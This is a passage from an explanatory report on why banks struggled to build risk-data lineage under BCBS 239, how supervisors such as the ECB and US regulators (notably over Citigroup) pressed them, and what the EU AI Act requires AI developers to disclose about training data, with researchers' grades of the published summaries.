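Supervisors have differed on whether management or technology is the bigger problem. The ECB emphasised unclear responsibility in 2018, whereas the Basel Committee in 2023 called fragmented and outdated systems the leading challenge. The two views are compatible, because managers decide whether anyone does the work that old systems create. But the Committee also warned that strong governance alone cannot overcome outdated systems, so even a bank with a committed board would need years to build lineage.

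### Why a finished map goes out of date

Lineage describes systems that keep changing. The ECB wants a bank's central data team to take part in any change that materially affects risk data, such as a merger, outsourcing, a new product or an upgrade to an existing tool. If a developer adds even one exception to a formula, the lineage is wrong until somebody updates it. EY warns in its paper that lineage quickly becomes outdated unless banks automate it.

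Even a low error rate is a problem when a figure passes through many steps. Suppose that a figure's route has 20 steps, that the bank has documented each one correctly with a probability of 0.98, and that mistakes in different steps are unrelated. The probability that the whole chain is correct is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

or 67%, so one chain in three contains at least one mistake. To get 95% of such chains entirely right, the bank would have to document each step correctly 99.7% of the time.

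A lineage map becomes less accurate when staff don't record changes. Suppose the map is perfect on 1 January, a fifth of its steps change during the year, and staff fail to record one in ten of those changes. By the end of the year, 2% of the steps are wrong, and the probability that a 20-step chain is entirely correct has fallen from 100% to 67%. If this continues and nobody finds the earlier mistakes, that probability falls to about 30% after three years.

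Mistakes probably cluster, as banks' ratings do, which would leave more chains free of them. A 20-step chain with one mistake can still help someone trace the cause of an error, since the other 19 steps are right. But that person does not know which step is wrong, and an auditor would have to recheck the chain before relying on it.

Di Maria and colleagues propose that a bank test its lineage documents by counting how many of its recorded data errors they help it trace to a cause. In their invented example, the bank can trace 96 of 120, or 80%. The test shows whether the documents work when somebody needs them, but it covers only the data routes on which somebody has noticed an error.

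### Ways to record lineage

Banks can draw lineage by hand, extract it from code or capture it while programs run.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by hand | Staff ask developers and users what happens to the data, and write it down | Steps that people forget, and changes made since they were asked |
| Extracted from code | A tool reads programs and database queries to work out which columns feed which | Typed corrections, paper, suppliers' code, and instructions that a program puts together only as it runs |
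| Captured as jobs run | Each program logs the data it reads and writes | Programs that did not run in the period, tools that keep no log, and often the formula itself |

The first method is slow, and EY considers it unsustainable across a whole bank, but it is the only one of the three that can record a phone call, a paper form or an analyst's reason for a correction.

A tool that reads code finds every path the code allows, including paths that data no longer takes, so someone may have to remove the unused ones. It may also miss the link when one system exports a file and another imports it under a different name.

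Logs show what happened and when, so they are good evidence about last night's report. But a program that a bank uses only in a crisis won't appear in a normal month's logs, and crisis reports were the main concern behind BCBS 239. A fire drill would help by running those programs so that they appear in the logs.

None of the automatic methods would reliably catch the analyst's spreadsheet correction in the shipping example. A bank therefore needs automatic lineage for its programs and some manual records of everything else, and it has to join the two.

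Banks also save work by tracing only part of the chain. According to EY, many trace a figure back only to a "trusted" source, such as a central database with good controls, and not to the point where the data entered the bank. In the calculation above, cutting the chain from 20 steps to 12 would raise the probability of a fully correct chain from 67% to 78%. But the bank could not trace errors that arose before the trusted source, and the ECB expects lineage to start at the point of entry. Documenting shared data once is a shortcut with fewer drawbacks. Di Maria and colleagues note that most credit risk models draw on the same first layer of raw data, so a bank need not map that layer again for each model.

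### What it costs

The best-known cost estimate covers much more than lineage. McKinsey's *A marathon, not a sprint* puts the banking industry's additional investment in risk and finance data and technology at $12 billion to $15 billion, with an average of $230 million for a G-SIB and $75 million for a bank that matters mainly to one country's economy. McKinsey based the estimate on a survey it ran with the Institute of International Finance, which represents banks. The figures may be too high, because McKinsey sells this kind of work and a banking association gains if regulation looks expensive. But they also predate the ECB's demand for lineage at attribute level, which would make them too low for a European bank today. McKinsey's *Living with BCBS 239*, published in 2017 and based on a later survey with the same association, reported that compliance levels were falling despite the investment.

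Deloitte's *BCBS 239 benchmark survey 2024* (2024) found that three-quarters of the banks surveyed had fewer than 1,000 critical data elements, and that projects to implement the principles or repair failings took three years on average.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the labour needed for mapping alone. A bank with 1,000 critical data elements and 20 steps for each would have 20,000 steps to map. If each step takes half a day to two days to investigate and document, the first map would take 45 to 180 person-years, at 220 working days a year. If one step in five changes every year, and an update takes as long as the original work, the bank would also need 9 to 36 full-time staff to keep the map current. The times per step are guesses, and routes that share steps would reduce the total. Still, the estimate suggests that a large bank can afford to map its critical data, and that most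 of the $230 million probably went on changing systems.

Even with enough money, a bank may struggle to build lineage if skilled people are scarce. The Basel Committee lists keeping skilled staff and finding subject experts among the recurring difficulties in its case studies. ECB inspectors found that some banks had no plans for an independent validation unit, partly because of staffing problems.

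Consultancies disagree about whether detailed lineage is worth the expense. Deloitte's *The new frontiers of data lineage in banking* argues that large programmes for attribute-level lineage are costly, hard to maintain and often bring little business value. EY's paper promises benefits from faster product launches to selling data, but gives no measurements. Both firms have a commercial interest in their advice, since Deloitte presents a more selective approach and EY recommends early investment in automation. Deloitte's criticism is easier to believe because it matches what banks told the ECB. EY's more modest claims, such as that lineage shows which reports a system change will affect, are also plausible.

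### Can AI read the old code?

The Basel Committee found in its 2023 report that artificial intelligence had not yet materially affected how banks gather and report risk data. Banks hoped it would automate documentation, discover data flows and maintain lineage, but the Committee said many still lacked good data, which it considered a precondition for any digital project.

That finding is now a poor guide because it rests on assessments from June 2022 and a meeting with banks in March 2023, and AI models have become far better at reading and writing software since then. The Committee's objection is also weaker for lineage than for other uses of AI, because a model that works out how a program calculates exposure mainly needs the program, rather than the accurate loan data it would need to predict loan losses.

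There is still little evidence from banks on how well AI tools work for lineage. EY includes language models among the tools that can identify the rules by which data changes, but does not report how much time they save or how often they are wrong. In Deloitte's 2026 survey, the level of detail in lineage was still a challenge for banks, so AI tools had not solved the problem across the industry by then, though they may have made the work cheaper at some banks.

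AI models will probably make lineage easier to build and keep current. Much of the cost of reconstructing lineage comes from paying skilled people to read undocumented code, and an AI model can quickly produce a first draft of that work. The bank can then test the draft. If the draft describes a program as multiplying the dollar balance by the previous day's exchange rate, the bank can apply that rule to last month's data and compare the result with the program's output. Repeating this process whenever the code changes would slow the rate at which the lineage map goes out of date. The bank would still need very low error rates, because an AI model or a human analyst who gets 98% of steps right will make at least one mistake in about a third of 20-step chains.

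The savings should be smaller outside the code. An AI model can read a scanned form or a spreadsheet if someone gives it the file, but it cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down or inspect a supplier's program without access. It also cannot settle which department should own a field or persuade a board to pay for repairs to the source system.

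## Why did supervisory pressure not close the gap?

A board that won't pay to repair its bank's data may reconsider if supervisors make delay expensive. In 2013 the Basel Committee told supervisors to have the means to do this, but in practice they relied mostly on letters and reviews.

### The tools and their use

Principle 13 covers what supervisors should do about a bank that falls short. They should require it to correct its failings, set a timetable for the work, and have procedures for applying more pressure if the bank does not do enough. The Basel Committee listed tools of very different strength:

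- closer supervision of the bank;
- an independent review by a third party, such as the bank's external auditor;
- a capital add-on, which is extra capital that a supervisor makes a bank hold because of a weakness;
- limits on the bank's risks or growth, if poor data causes significant weaknesses in its risk management;
- a condition that the bank show it can aggregate the risk data from a new business or acquisition before it goes ahead.

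The Committee described the capital add-on as "a risk mitigant and incentive". A bank that cannot measure its exposures may be taking more risk than it knows, and extra capital would absorb some of the resulting losses. Capital is also expensive, so the bank has a reason to repair its data and get the add-on removed.

Ten years later, the Basel Committee found that supervisors of the largest banks had commonly sent follow-up letters about their findings and ordered banks to commission independent reviews. Capital add-ons and restrictions on business activities or on capital distributions such as dividends were also available, but supervisors had "only very rarely" used them, even though several banks had made little progress. The Committee recommended that supervisors consider these stronger measures, along with fines, when a bank had left significant failings uncorrected for a long time.

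### What delay costs a bank

A bank pays for repairs now, but a penalty may come years later or never. This can lead to repeated delay, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a repair programme costs €200 million whenever the bank carries it out. At a cost of capital of 8% a year, postponing the programme by a year saves €16 million. But the bank then forgoes the €8 million a year that better data would save in manual work, and it runs a 2% chance that year of a €100 million penalty, an expected cost of €2 million. Waiting a year therefore saves €16 million and costs €10 million, so the bank waits, and it has the same reason to wait again the next year.

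| Supervisor's policy | Saved by waiting a year | Manual work not saved | Expected cost of the measure | Net result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a €100 million fine | €16m | €8m | €2m | gain of €6m |
| 10% chance of a €100 million fine | €16m | €8m | €10m | loss of €2m |
| 2% chance of a €500 million fine | €16m | €8m | €10m | loss of €2m |
| Capital add-on until the repair is complete | €16m | €8m | €15m | loss of €7m |

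The last row assumes that the add-on is €250 million and that each euro of capital costs the bank six cents a year more than a borrowed euro. The add-on works well here because its cost is certain and lasts as long as the problem does. A letter adds almost nothing to the cost of waiting unless the bank believes something worse will follow.

The example leaves out the losses that good data might prevent. If better data would remove a 1% yearly chance of losing €1 billion, waiting would cost another €10 million a year on average, and the bank should start at once, even with no penalty. The Committee had such benefits in mind in 2013 when it wrote that the principles' long-term benefits would outweigh the investment. But banks rarely record such losses, so their own calculations probably leave this benefit out.

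Banks and their managers have other reasons to delay. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years would go through the disruption of the repair and leave the benefit to a successor. A bank that expects better software or a new loan system soon may also expect the repair to cost less if it waits.

Confidentiality also removes possible pressure from the market. Supervisors usually give banks their assessments privately, in a report, letter or meeting. Investors might demand a higher return on a bank's bonds if they knew it had a low rating for data accuracy, but they don't see the ratings. Rival banks don't see them either, so a good rating brings little commercial advantage.

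The example also fits the Committee's 2013 warning about fading memories of the crisis, because directors who remember 2008 will estimate a higher chance of a large loss than directors who do not. Supervisors could have offset the effect of fading memories, but only by strengthening their measures over time.

### Other explanations

Besides weak incentives, gaps in national rules may have contributed to the delay. Some jurisdictions never put the principles into their rules, so supervisors there had no specific rule to enforce, which probably made some of them more cautious. But these gaps cannot explain why supervisors as a group used milder measures, since the Committee found that they had stronger ones available. American regulators also used their general powers over risk management to fine Citigroup heavily over its data. A better test would compare ratings in countries that did and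 did not adopt the principles, but the Committee doesn't publish ratings by country.

The lack of an agreed proof of completion seems to matter more. Without fixed thresholds for the ratings, a bank cannot be sure when it has finished. A supervisor that penalises a bank may also have to defend the decision in court, and "your data architecture is not integrated enough" is harder to defend than "you did not deliver this document by 31 May". Sending a letter instead avoids that risk. Supervisors could have reduced the problem by turning the principles into specific tasks for each bank, and under Principle 13 they were already supposed to set timetables for remedial work.

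Supervisors' expectations also rose, most clearly when the ECB demanded lineage for individual fields. This gives a bank a respectable reason to wait, because it may have to redo work it finishes early. It also makes penalizing a bank that met the older standard look unfair. But rising expectations do not excuse a bank that still lacks a data dictionary or consistent customer codes, both of which have been in the text since 2013.

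Supervisors may have had too few technical staff, but the evidence is indirect. In 2013 the Committee suggested that supervisors might engage technical experts to help assess banks' plans. Supervisors also often use independent reviews, which banks have to arrange. This would fit a shortage too, although supervisors may simply find the reviews useful.

*Timely remediation for more resilient banks*, an article in the ECB's supervision newsletter (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026), reports that the banks the ECB supervises directly had about 12,000 open measures at the end of 2025, or around 100 per bank. A measure is an action that the ECB has asked a bank to take. If following up each one takes a supervisor three days a year, which is a guess, following up all of them would occupy about 160 people full time. Most of these measures have nothing to do with lineage, but they compete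 with it for the same supervisors' attention.

These explanations can all be true. Unclear proof of completion and scarce staff make penalties harder to impose and therefore unlikely, which gives a bank less reason to hurry.

### The case for patience

Leniency may have been reasonable, because ratings had generally improved and most banks were at least largely compliant by 2022. One slightly late report would not justify making such a bank hold hundreds of millions more in capital.

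Rushing is also risky, because a bank replacing the system that holds its loans has to move millions of records without losing any while customers keep using their accounts. One bank in the Committee's case studies moved its risk data to new central systems in controlled stages to limit the operational risk. A severe penalty for missing a deadline might have led it to move everything at once, or to rely on another layer of spreadsheets that would produce the required report but add undocumented steps.

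A fine does not fix a bank's data, and the bank may pay part of it from the budget for fixing the data. Publishing poor ratings could be worse, since depositors might withdraw money from a bank that is sound apart from its weak data. The Committee also accepted that banks could comply in different ways and did not want them to converge on a single approach, which argues against punishing a bank for an unusual plan.

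These arguments are persuasive for banks that were improving and had only minor work left, but much weaker for a bank that stayed at 2 for several assessments. The danger of rushing a system change justifies a long timetable, but it doesn't justify letting a bank miss agreed dates without consequence. The concern about diverting money from repairs applies less to a capital add-on, because the bank keeps the capital. An add-on would be sensible even if it did not speed up the work, because it protects against risks that the bank cannot yet measure.

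The Committee seems to have reached a similar view. It still advised treating banks in proportion to their size and complexity, and called for stronger measures only for long-standing failings.

### Citigroup

Regulators did impose large public penalties on Citigroup over data. In the summer of 2020, Citigroup mistakenly paid $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Staff had made the payment manually, and the bank blamed human error.

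Later that year two American regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, each issued a consent order, a public enforcement order whose terms the bank agreed to. The OCC also fined the bank $400 million, according to American Banker's *How much damage will Citi incur from its 'bad report card'?*.

The regulators' objections went well beyond the Revlon payment. Banking Exchange reported that they had found "ongoing deficiencies" in several areas of risk management and internal control, including data quality. The OCC told Citi to redesign its data architecture and IT to minimise manual adjustments and maximise "straight-through processing", in which a transaction runs from start to finish without anyone re-entering data. Banking Dive suggested this might refer directly to the Revlon payment. The requirement also resembles the parts of BCBS 239 on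 data architecture and automation, although the orders covered much more than risk data.

Jane Fraser became Citi's chief executive in 2021 and started a multi-year programme to simplify and modernise the bank. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reviewed the work in 2023, it still found deficiencies in how Citi managed data quality. It also judged that the bank's compensating controls, the extra checks meant to limit the harm from a weakness until it is fixed, were ineffective.

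In July 2024 the Federal Reserve and the OCC fined Citi again, for a total of almost $136 million. The Federal Reserve imposed $60.6 million of that because Citi had made "insufficient progress remediating its problems with data quality management", as quoted in The Stack. The OCC also amended its 2020 order to make Citi submit a process for reviewing whether it was devoting enough resources to the repairs. Fraser acknowledged that progress on data quality had been too slow.

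The OCC removed that amendment on 18 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025) called the decision a sign that the bank was closer to finishing. Reuters had reported a day earlier, according to Banking Dive, that the Federal Reserve had closed three notices requiring Citi to fix problems with trading risk.

Citi (2025) responded that most of its programmes were "at or nearly at target-state", and its annual report for 2025 put the share at more than 80%. But American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action* reports that the OCC had removed only the amendment, and that the original order and the Federal Reserve's order remained in force.

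The orders were still in place in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) reported that Citi aimed to submit an internal audit to its regulators by the first quarter of 2027, hoping they would lift the orders. By then more than six years will have passed since the Revlon payment.

#### What did the penalties change?

Citi's fines, about $536 million in total, came after the failure, so they could affect its earlier decisions only if the bank had expected them. They were also small beside a technology budget of several billion dollars. The total is more than twice the average that McKinsey estimated a G-SIB would invest in its risk and finance data, which would give a bank expecting such a penalty good reason to start repairs early, but Citi's repair programme is far broader than the one McKinsey priced.

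Three years after the first penalty, the New York Fed still found serious problems at Citi. The penalty may have had some effect, since large data projects take years and Citi might have moved even more slowly without the order. But the regulators, who could compare the bank's plans with the work done, judged the progress insufficient, and Fraser agreed.

Citi seems to have made better progress after the second penalty. The OCC withdrew its amendment 17 months after imposing it, and Citi reported that most of its programmes were close to complete. But this evidence is not very strong. Citi measures itself against a target state it chose, and banks have often rated themselves more highly than their supervisors did. A regulator may also ease an order because its policy has changed rather than because the bank has improved. And work that began in 2021 would have started to show results around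 2025 even without the second penalty.

The lasting orders may have mattered more than the fines. A bank pays a fine once, but an order stays public until the regulator lifts it, so investors and journalists can ask the chief executive about it every quarter. Citi has called the repair programme its "No. 1 priority" and hopes that ending the orders will let it grow faster. Most G-SIBs with weak risk data have instead faced letters and confidential ratings, which outsiders do not see.

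One case cannot show how much faster other banks would have moved under similar pressure, but it does suggest that pressure has limits. Citi needed more than six years even with public orders, two rounds of fines and a chief executive committed to the work. Stronger supervision could probably have brought many banks closer to compliance by 2022, but the original three-year deadline would still have been unrealistic for a bank with systems as complicated as Citi's.

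### How the ECB increased the pressure

Since 2022 the ECB has taken a different approach, which it developed in its work on climate risk. That year it found shortcomings in how banks managed climate risk and sent each significant bank a letter setting deadlines specific to that bank. If a bank missed them, the ECB imposed a binding requirement, with periodic penalty payments that would build up for each day the bank failed to comply.

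On 8 February 2024, the ECB required Crédit Agricole, one of Europe's largest banks, to assess by 31 May which climate and environmental risks were material to its business. The bank did not comply, and the ECB imposed penalties of €7,551,050, according to ESG Post's *ECB imposes €7.55m penalty on Crédit Agricole S.A. over climate risk breach*. ABANCA, a Spanish bank, also had to pay a penalty for failing to identify its climate risks sufficiently.

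The sum was small for a bank of Crédit Agricole's size, but the ECB can charge much more. According to A&L Goodbody, it can charge up to 5% of a bank's average daily turnover for each day of the breach, for up to six months, after which it may take further action. Over six months, the maximum comes to about 2.5% of annual turnover. A bank with an annual turnover of €4 billion could be charged up to about €550,000 a day, or €100 million in total.

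A daily charge suits the problem in the invented example because the bank pays for each day it is late, so it still has a reason to finish after missing the deadline. But the requirement must be specific enough for the ECB to tell on which day the bank met it. "Assess which climate risks are material" comes fairly close to that, and so would "document the lineage of these forty indicators", but "strive towards a single source" is too vague.

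#### Why a binding decision comes first

The ECB's legal powers help explain why it moves in steps. Under the regulation that governs its supervision, the ECB itself can fine a bank for breaching EU law that applies directly. For breaches of national law, it can instruct the national authority to open proceedings. National authorities did so 24 times at its request in 2024, according to ECB slides (2025). The ECB can also impose fines or periodic penalties on a bank that disobeys one of its decisions.

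Because the euro-area duty behind BCBS 239 comes from national laws, the ECB generally cannot fine a bank directly for poor lineage. It has to go through a national authority, or issue a binding decision about that bank's data and penalize the bank if it disobeys. A follow-up letter is quicker to write, but a bank that disobeys one does not face a periodic penalty.

A bank that reports a wrong capital figure is in a different position, because the main capital rules are in an EU regulation that applies directly. The ECB fined J.P. Morgan SE, the American group's EU bank, €12.18 million for misreporting its capital requirements for up to 21 consecutive quarters, according to FF News' *ECB Sanctions J.P. Morgan for Misreporting Capital Requirements* (2026). Better data controls might have caught the errors earlier, but the ECB fined the bank for the wrong figures, so a bank with poor lineage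 and correct figures would not have committed this breach.

EU law also allows the ECB to remove members of a bank's management body who no longer meet the legal requirements for their role. Removal could affect a director more than a fine that shareholders pay. But it's a drastic response to a delayed data project, and the ECB would have to show that the director was unfit, which a late lineage map would rarely prove by itself.

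#### From climate risk to risk data

In May 2024, the month the ECB published its guide on risk data, its chief supervisor Claudia Buch promised in a blog post quoted by BusinessLIVE (2024) that supervisors would "expeditiously increase the severity" of their tools if a bank did too little to fix a weakness. The promise followed an expert group's 2023 report and complaints from banks that the ECB's annual review was cumbersome and mostly box-ticking.

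The ECB has applied part of this approach to risk data. In 2024 it imposed qualitative requirements on several banks to close gaps in their data aggregation and reporting, according to PwC Legal, and it did so again in its 2026 review. These orders go further than a letter, but there appears to be no published case in which the ECB has imposed a periodic penalty or removed a manager over risk data. Banks may have complied in time, or their deadlines may not have passed. The ECB may also have been more reluctant to impose penalties over a large data project than over a missing assessment of climate risk.

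Hedder's *ECB to Crack Down on Banks Ignoring Supervisory Demands* summarises a Bloomberg report that the ECB planned to put more pressure on slow banks in 2025 to clear its backlog of measures. At the time, the ECB did not publish data on how promptly banks responded.

#### Fewer measures, stronger follow-up

Since 2025 the ECB has been trying to shorten the list of things it enforces, while also promising stronger enforcement. Part of the reason is a wider push for efficiency. Elderson (2025), then vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in the speech *What good supervision looks like* that supervisors in many countries want regulation and supervision to be more targeted.

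Narring and colleagues describe two changes to how the ECB follows up remedial measures. Under a "tiered approach" introduced in 2025, a bank can close a low-severity measure itself once it has taken the required action. It no longer has to send documents, and supervisors do not check the result. The ECB also planned a one-off "refocusing exercise" for October 2026 to review all open measures by severity, age, progress and relevance to the bank's safety. Supervisors would drop or simplify the follow-up of minor measures and concentrate on the rest, using binding requirements or enforcement where a bank was too slow. Banks would still be responsible for fixing every problem. The ECB also gave a speech on the subject in October 2026, *Effective supervision through timely remediation* (2026).

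The ECB closed 1,200 more measures than it created in 2025, and the number still open had fallen by another 600 by August 2026. Narring and colleagues may be right to treat this as evidence that banks and supervisors are concentrating on what matters most. But the fall doesn't show that banks are fixing their weaknesses faster, because the ECB made low-severity measures easier to close in the same period.

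The new approach should help with lineage if the ECB rates the important gaps as severe. Supervisors with fewer minor measures to follow would have more time to check whether a bank's map matches its systems. A credible threat of penalties for a few serious failings would probably also be more effective than 100 open measures with no consequences. Risk data is one of the ECB's stated priorities, so many of its risk-data measures will probably stay in the stricter tier.

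One undocumented spreadsheet may look like a low-severity finding, which the bank can declare fixed without anyone checking. Fifty such spreadsheets feeding the same board report would be a serious weakness, but the supervisor might not notice it if each was reported as a separate minor finding.

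## What must AI developers document, and are the first rules being followed?

AI regulators mostly ask developers for a written description of their training data, covering what kinds of data they used, where it came from and how they prepared it. This should be much easier to produce than the lineage a bank supervisor can ask for, which traces a single figure back to its source. Yet developers have so far been late to comply, and their descriptions have often been vague. Five months after a European duty to summarise training data took effect, researchers looked at six of the best-known developers and could not find a summary from any of them.

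The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these laws. It is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, unlike BCBS 239.

### Which EU dates apply now?

The Act's duties take effect in stages. Some concern high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Others concern general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many products. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

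| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and public summary for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can enforce these duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Same duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

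The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Its recitals give two main reasons for the difficulty: the technical standards and the national bodies that would oversee compliance were both late. The standards matter because, once the EU officially publishes them, a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains.

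Like banks, developers of high-risk systems therefore lacked detailed enough guidance on what they had to do to comply. The Basel Committee kept its deadline and most banks missed it, whereas EU lawmakers postponed theirs. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that developers of general-purpose models got no extra time.

### What high-risk systems will have to document

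Three articles of the Act deal with records. Article 10 covers the data that a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) uses to train, validate and test the system. The provider's data management must cover where the data came from, how it was collected, and preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation. The provider must also examine the data for biases and gaps.

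Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. For training data, Annex IV requires this to include a general description of the datasets, their provenance and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them.

The documentation for a model that scores loan applicants might explain that the training data came from ten years of the bank's own loan records, that staff removed duplicate customers, and that they counted a loan as defaulted after 90 days without payment. Annex IV does not clearly require the provider to show attribute-level lineage, such as which column supplied each applicant's income or which line of code converted it from monthly to yearly.

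The wording of Article 10 is loose enough that a standards body or a strict regulator could still ask for it one day, as the ECB did under BCBS 239.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that someone can later work out when it created a risk. The Act specifies what the logs must cover only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. They would help an investigator trace a wrongful match back to its input, but they contain nothing about the data the provider used to train the system.

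Most providers will check their own compliance. They assess the system against the Act, sign a declaration and keep the documentation for ten years. An outside body takes part in some cases, mainly biometric systems and products that already need outside certification. National authorities can later demand the documentation and, where necessary, access to the datasets. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

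No compliance record exists yet, and one may build up slowly because systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

### The confidential file on general-purpose models

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models two duties on training data. One is to keep technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Authorities see this documentation only if they ask for it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

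The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, turns this list into a form. A provider that signs the Code's transparency chapter fills in the form, updates it when the model changes and keeps old versions for ten years after the model's release. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show compliance by other means. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

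Outsiders cannot tell how well companies keep these files, just as they cannot see a bank's ratings. The form also describes whole datasets rather than individual items, so the AI Office could learn from it that a developer had filtered web pages for quality, but not what happened to a given page.

### The public summary

Under the other duty, every provider of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. This is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Providers must use the six-page template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In it, they give general information about themselves, the model and the types of data, list their data sources, and describe how they respected copyright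 opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The middle section requires the most detail. A provider must name the large public datasets it used. For web pages it collected itself, it must identify its crawlers (the programs that download the pages), give the period of collection and list the top 10% of domains by volume of content taken. The rule on domains is lighter for small companies.

Other fields are much looser. A provider can describe the size of its text data as less than a billion tokens (words or parts of words), between a billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Two models could fall in the middle range even if one had learned from nearly 10,000 times as much text as the other. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed its own blueprint for the summary, with exact figures on size and composition. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it complains that the AI Office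 settled for broad ranges instead. The Irish lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe the result as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail".

Suppose a local newspaper wants to use a perfect summary to find out whether a model learned from its articles. The developer's crawler took pages from two million domains, so the summary lists the top 200,000. The newspaper's site ranks 350,000th, so it isn't listed. The developer also used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit publishes in dated versions. If the summary gives the version, the newspaper can search that version and find its pages.

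Even then, the newspaper does not know whether the model was trained on its pages, because the developer may have removed them as duplicates or filtered them out. Finding out would take a record of what happened to each page at those steps. This record is called lineage, and the template does not require it.

### What developers have published

At first the largest developers published very little. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that both companies described their training data only very briefly in the documents accompanying the models, much as they had before the law. The French developer Mistral wrote a section on training data for its new models, but it also fell far short of the template.

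The first systematic study was *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, working with Mozilla. In January 2026, the researchers looked for summaries by hand and with search engines and AI search tools. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document on its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not carry the template's title.

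To grade these five, they broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. An evaluator scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the important ones, and a second person verified the scores. The results went into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on the document).

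Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about public data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

The lab has continued the search, and its counts have risen quickly.

| Date | Summaries found | Models thought to lack a required summary |
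|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and the December figures from its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Much of the increase came around or after the start of enforcement, which suggests that the prospect of fines had an effect. But the lab also found more models that needed a summary, and the share that had one went from 66% (39 of 59) in August to 63% (80 of 126) in December. The true share may be lower, because some of the new summaries cover old Microsoft models, such as Phi-2, that do not need one until August 2027. It could also be higher, because the list of missing summaries is preliminary and companies may dispute some of the gaps, since one summary can cover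 several related models.

By December the lab had graded 64 of the 80.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models thought to lack a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
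| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |

Of all 64, six earned an A or A+ for transparency and 46 earned a C or C+. Twenty-seven earned a D+ or worse for usefulness. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had also published summaries.

#### What is missing from the summaries?

The most telling omissions are in fields that a provider either fills in or leaves empty. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but not the version, so the newspaper in the example could not have begun its search. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them.

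Other answers were noncommittal. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them. Google published one document for a whole family of models, even where the lab thought their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for related models, and these often showed real differences.

The grades are limited evidence because they reflect one research group's reading of the law. The group also counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that disclosed more than required, so a C does not mean that a company broke the law. The researchers used only public documents, so a well-written but false summary could earn an A. Developers that used little web data also have less to disclose. This partly explains the scores of 87% and 95% for Bria AI, which trains image models on licensed data.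 The missing lists of domains and versions are stronger evidence because anyone can check a summary against the template.

Small developers with modest budgets produced the best summaries, so the cost of filling in six pages cannot be the main obstacle. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded companies should be able to do the same. This is convincing for an item like the name of a crawler but less so for the whole document, because an open project built from public datasets has simpler sources than a company that combines web pages, licensed archives and its users' conversations. The large companies also have more to lose, since a precise list of sources could help a copyright holder sue them.

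### The Commission's first enforcement steps

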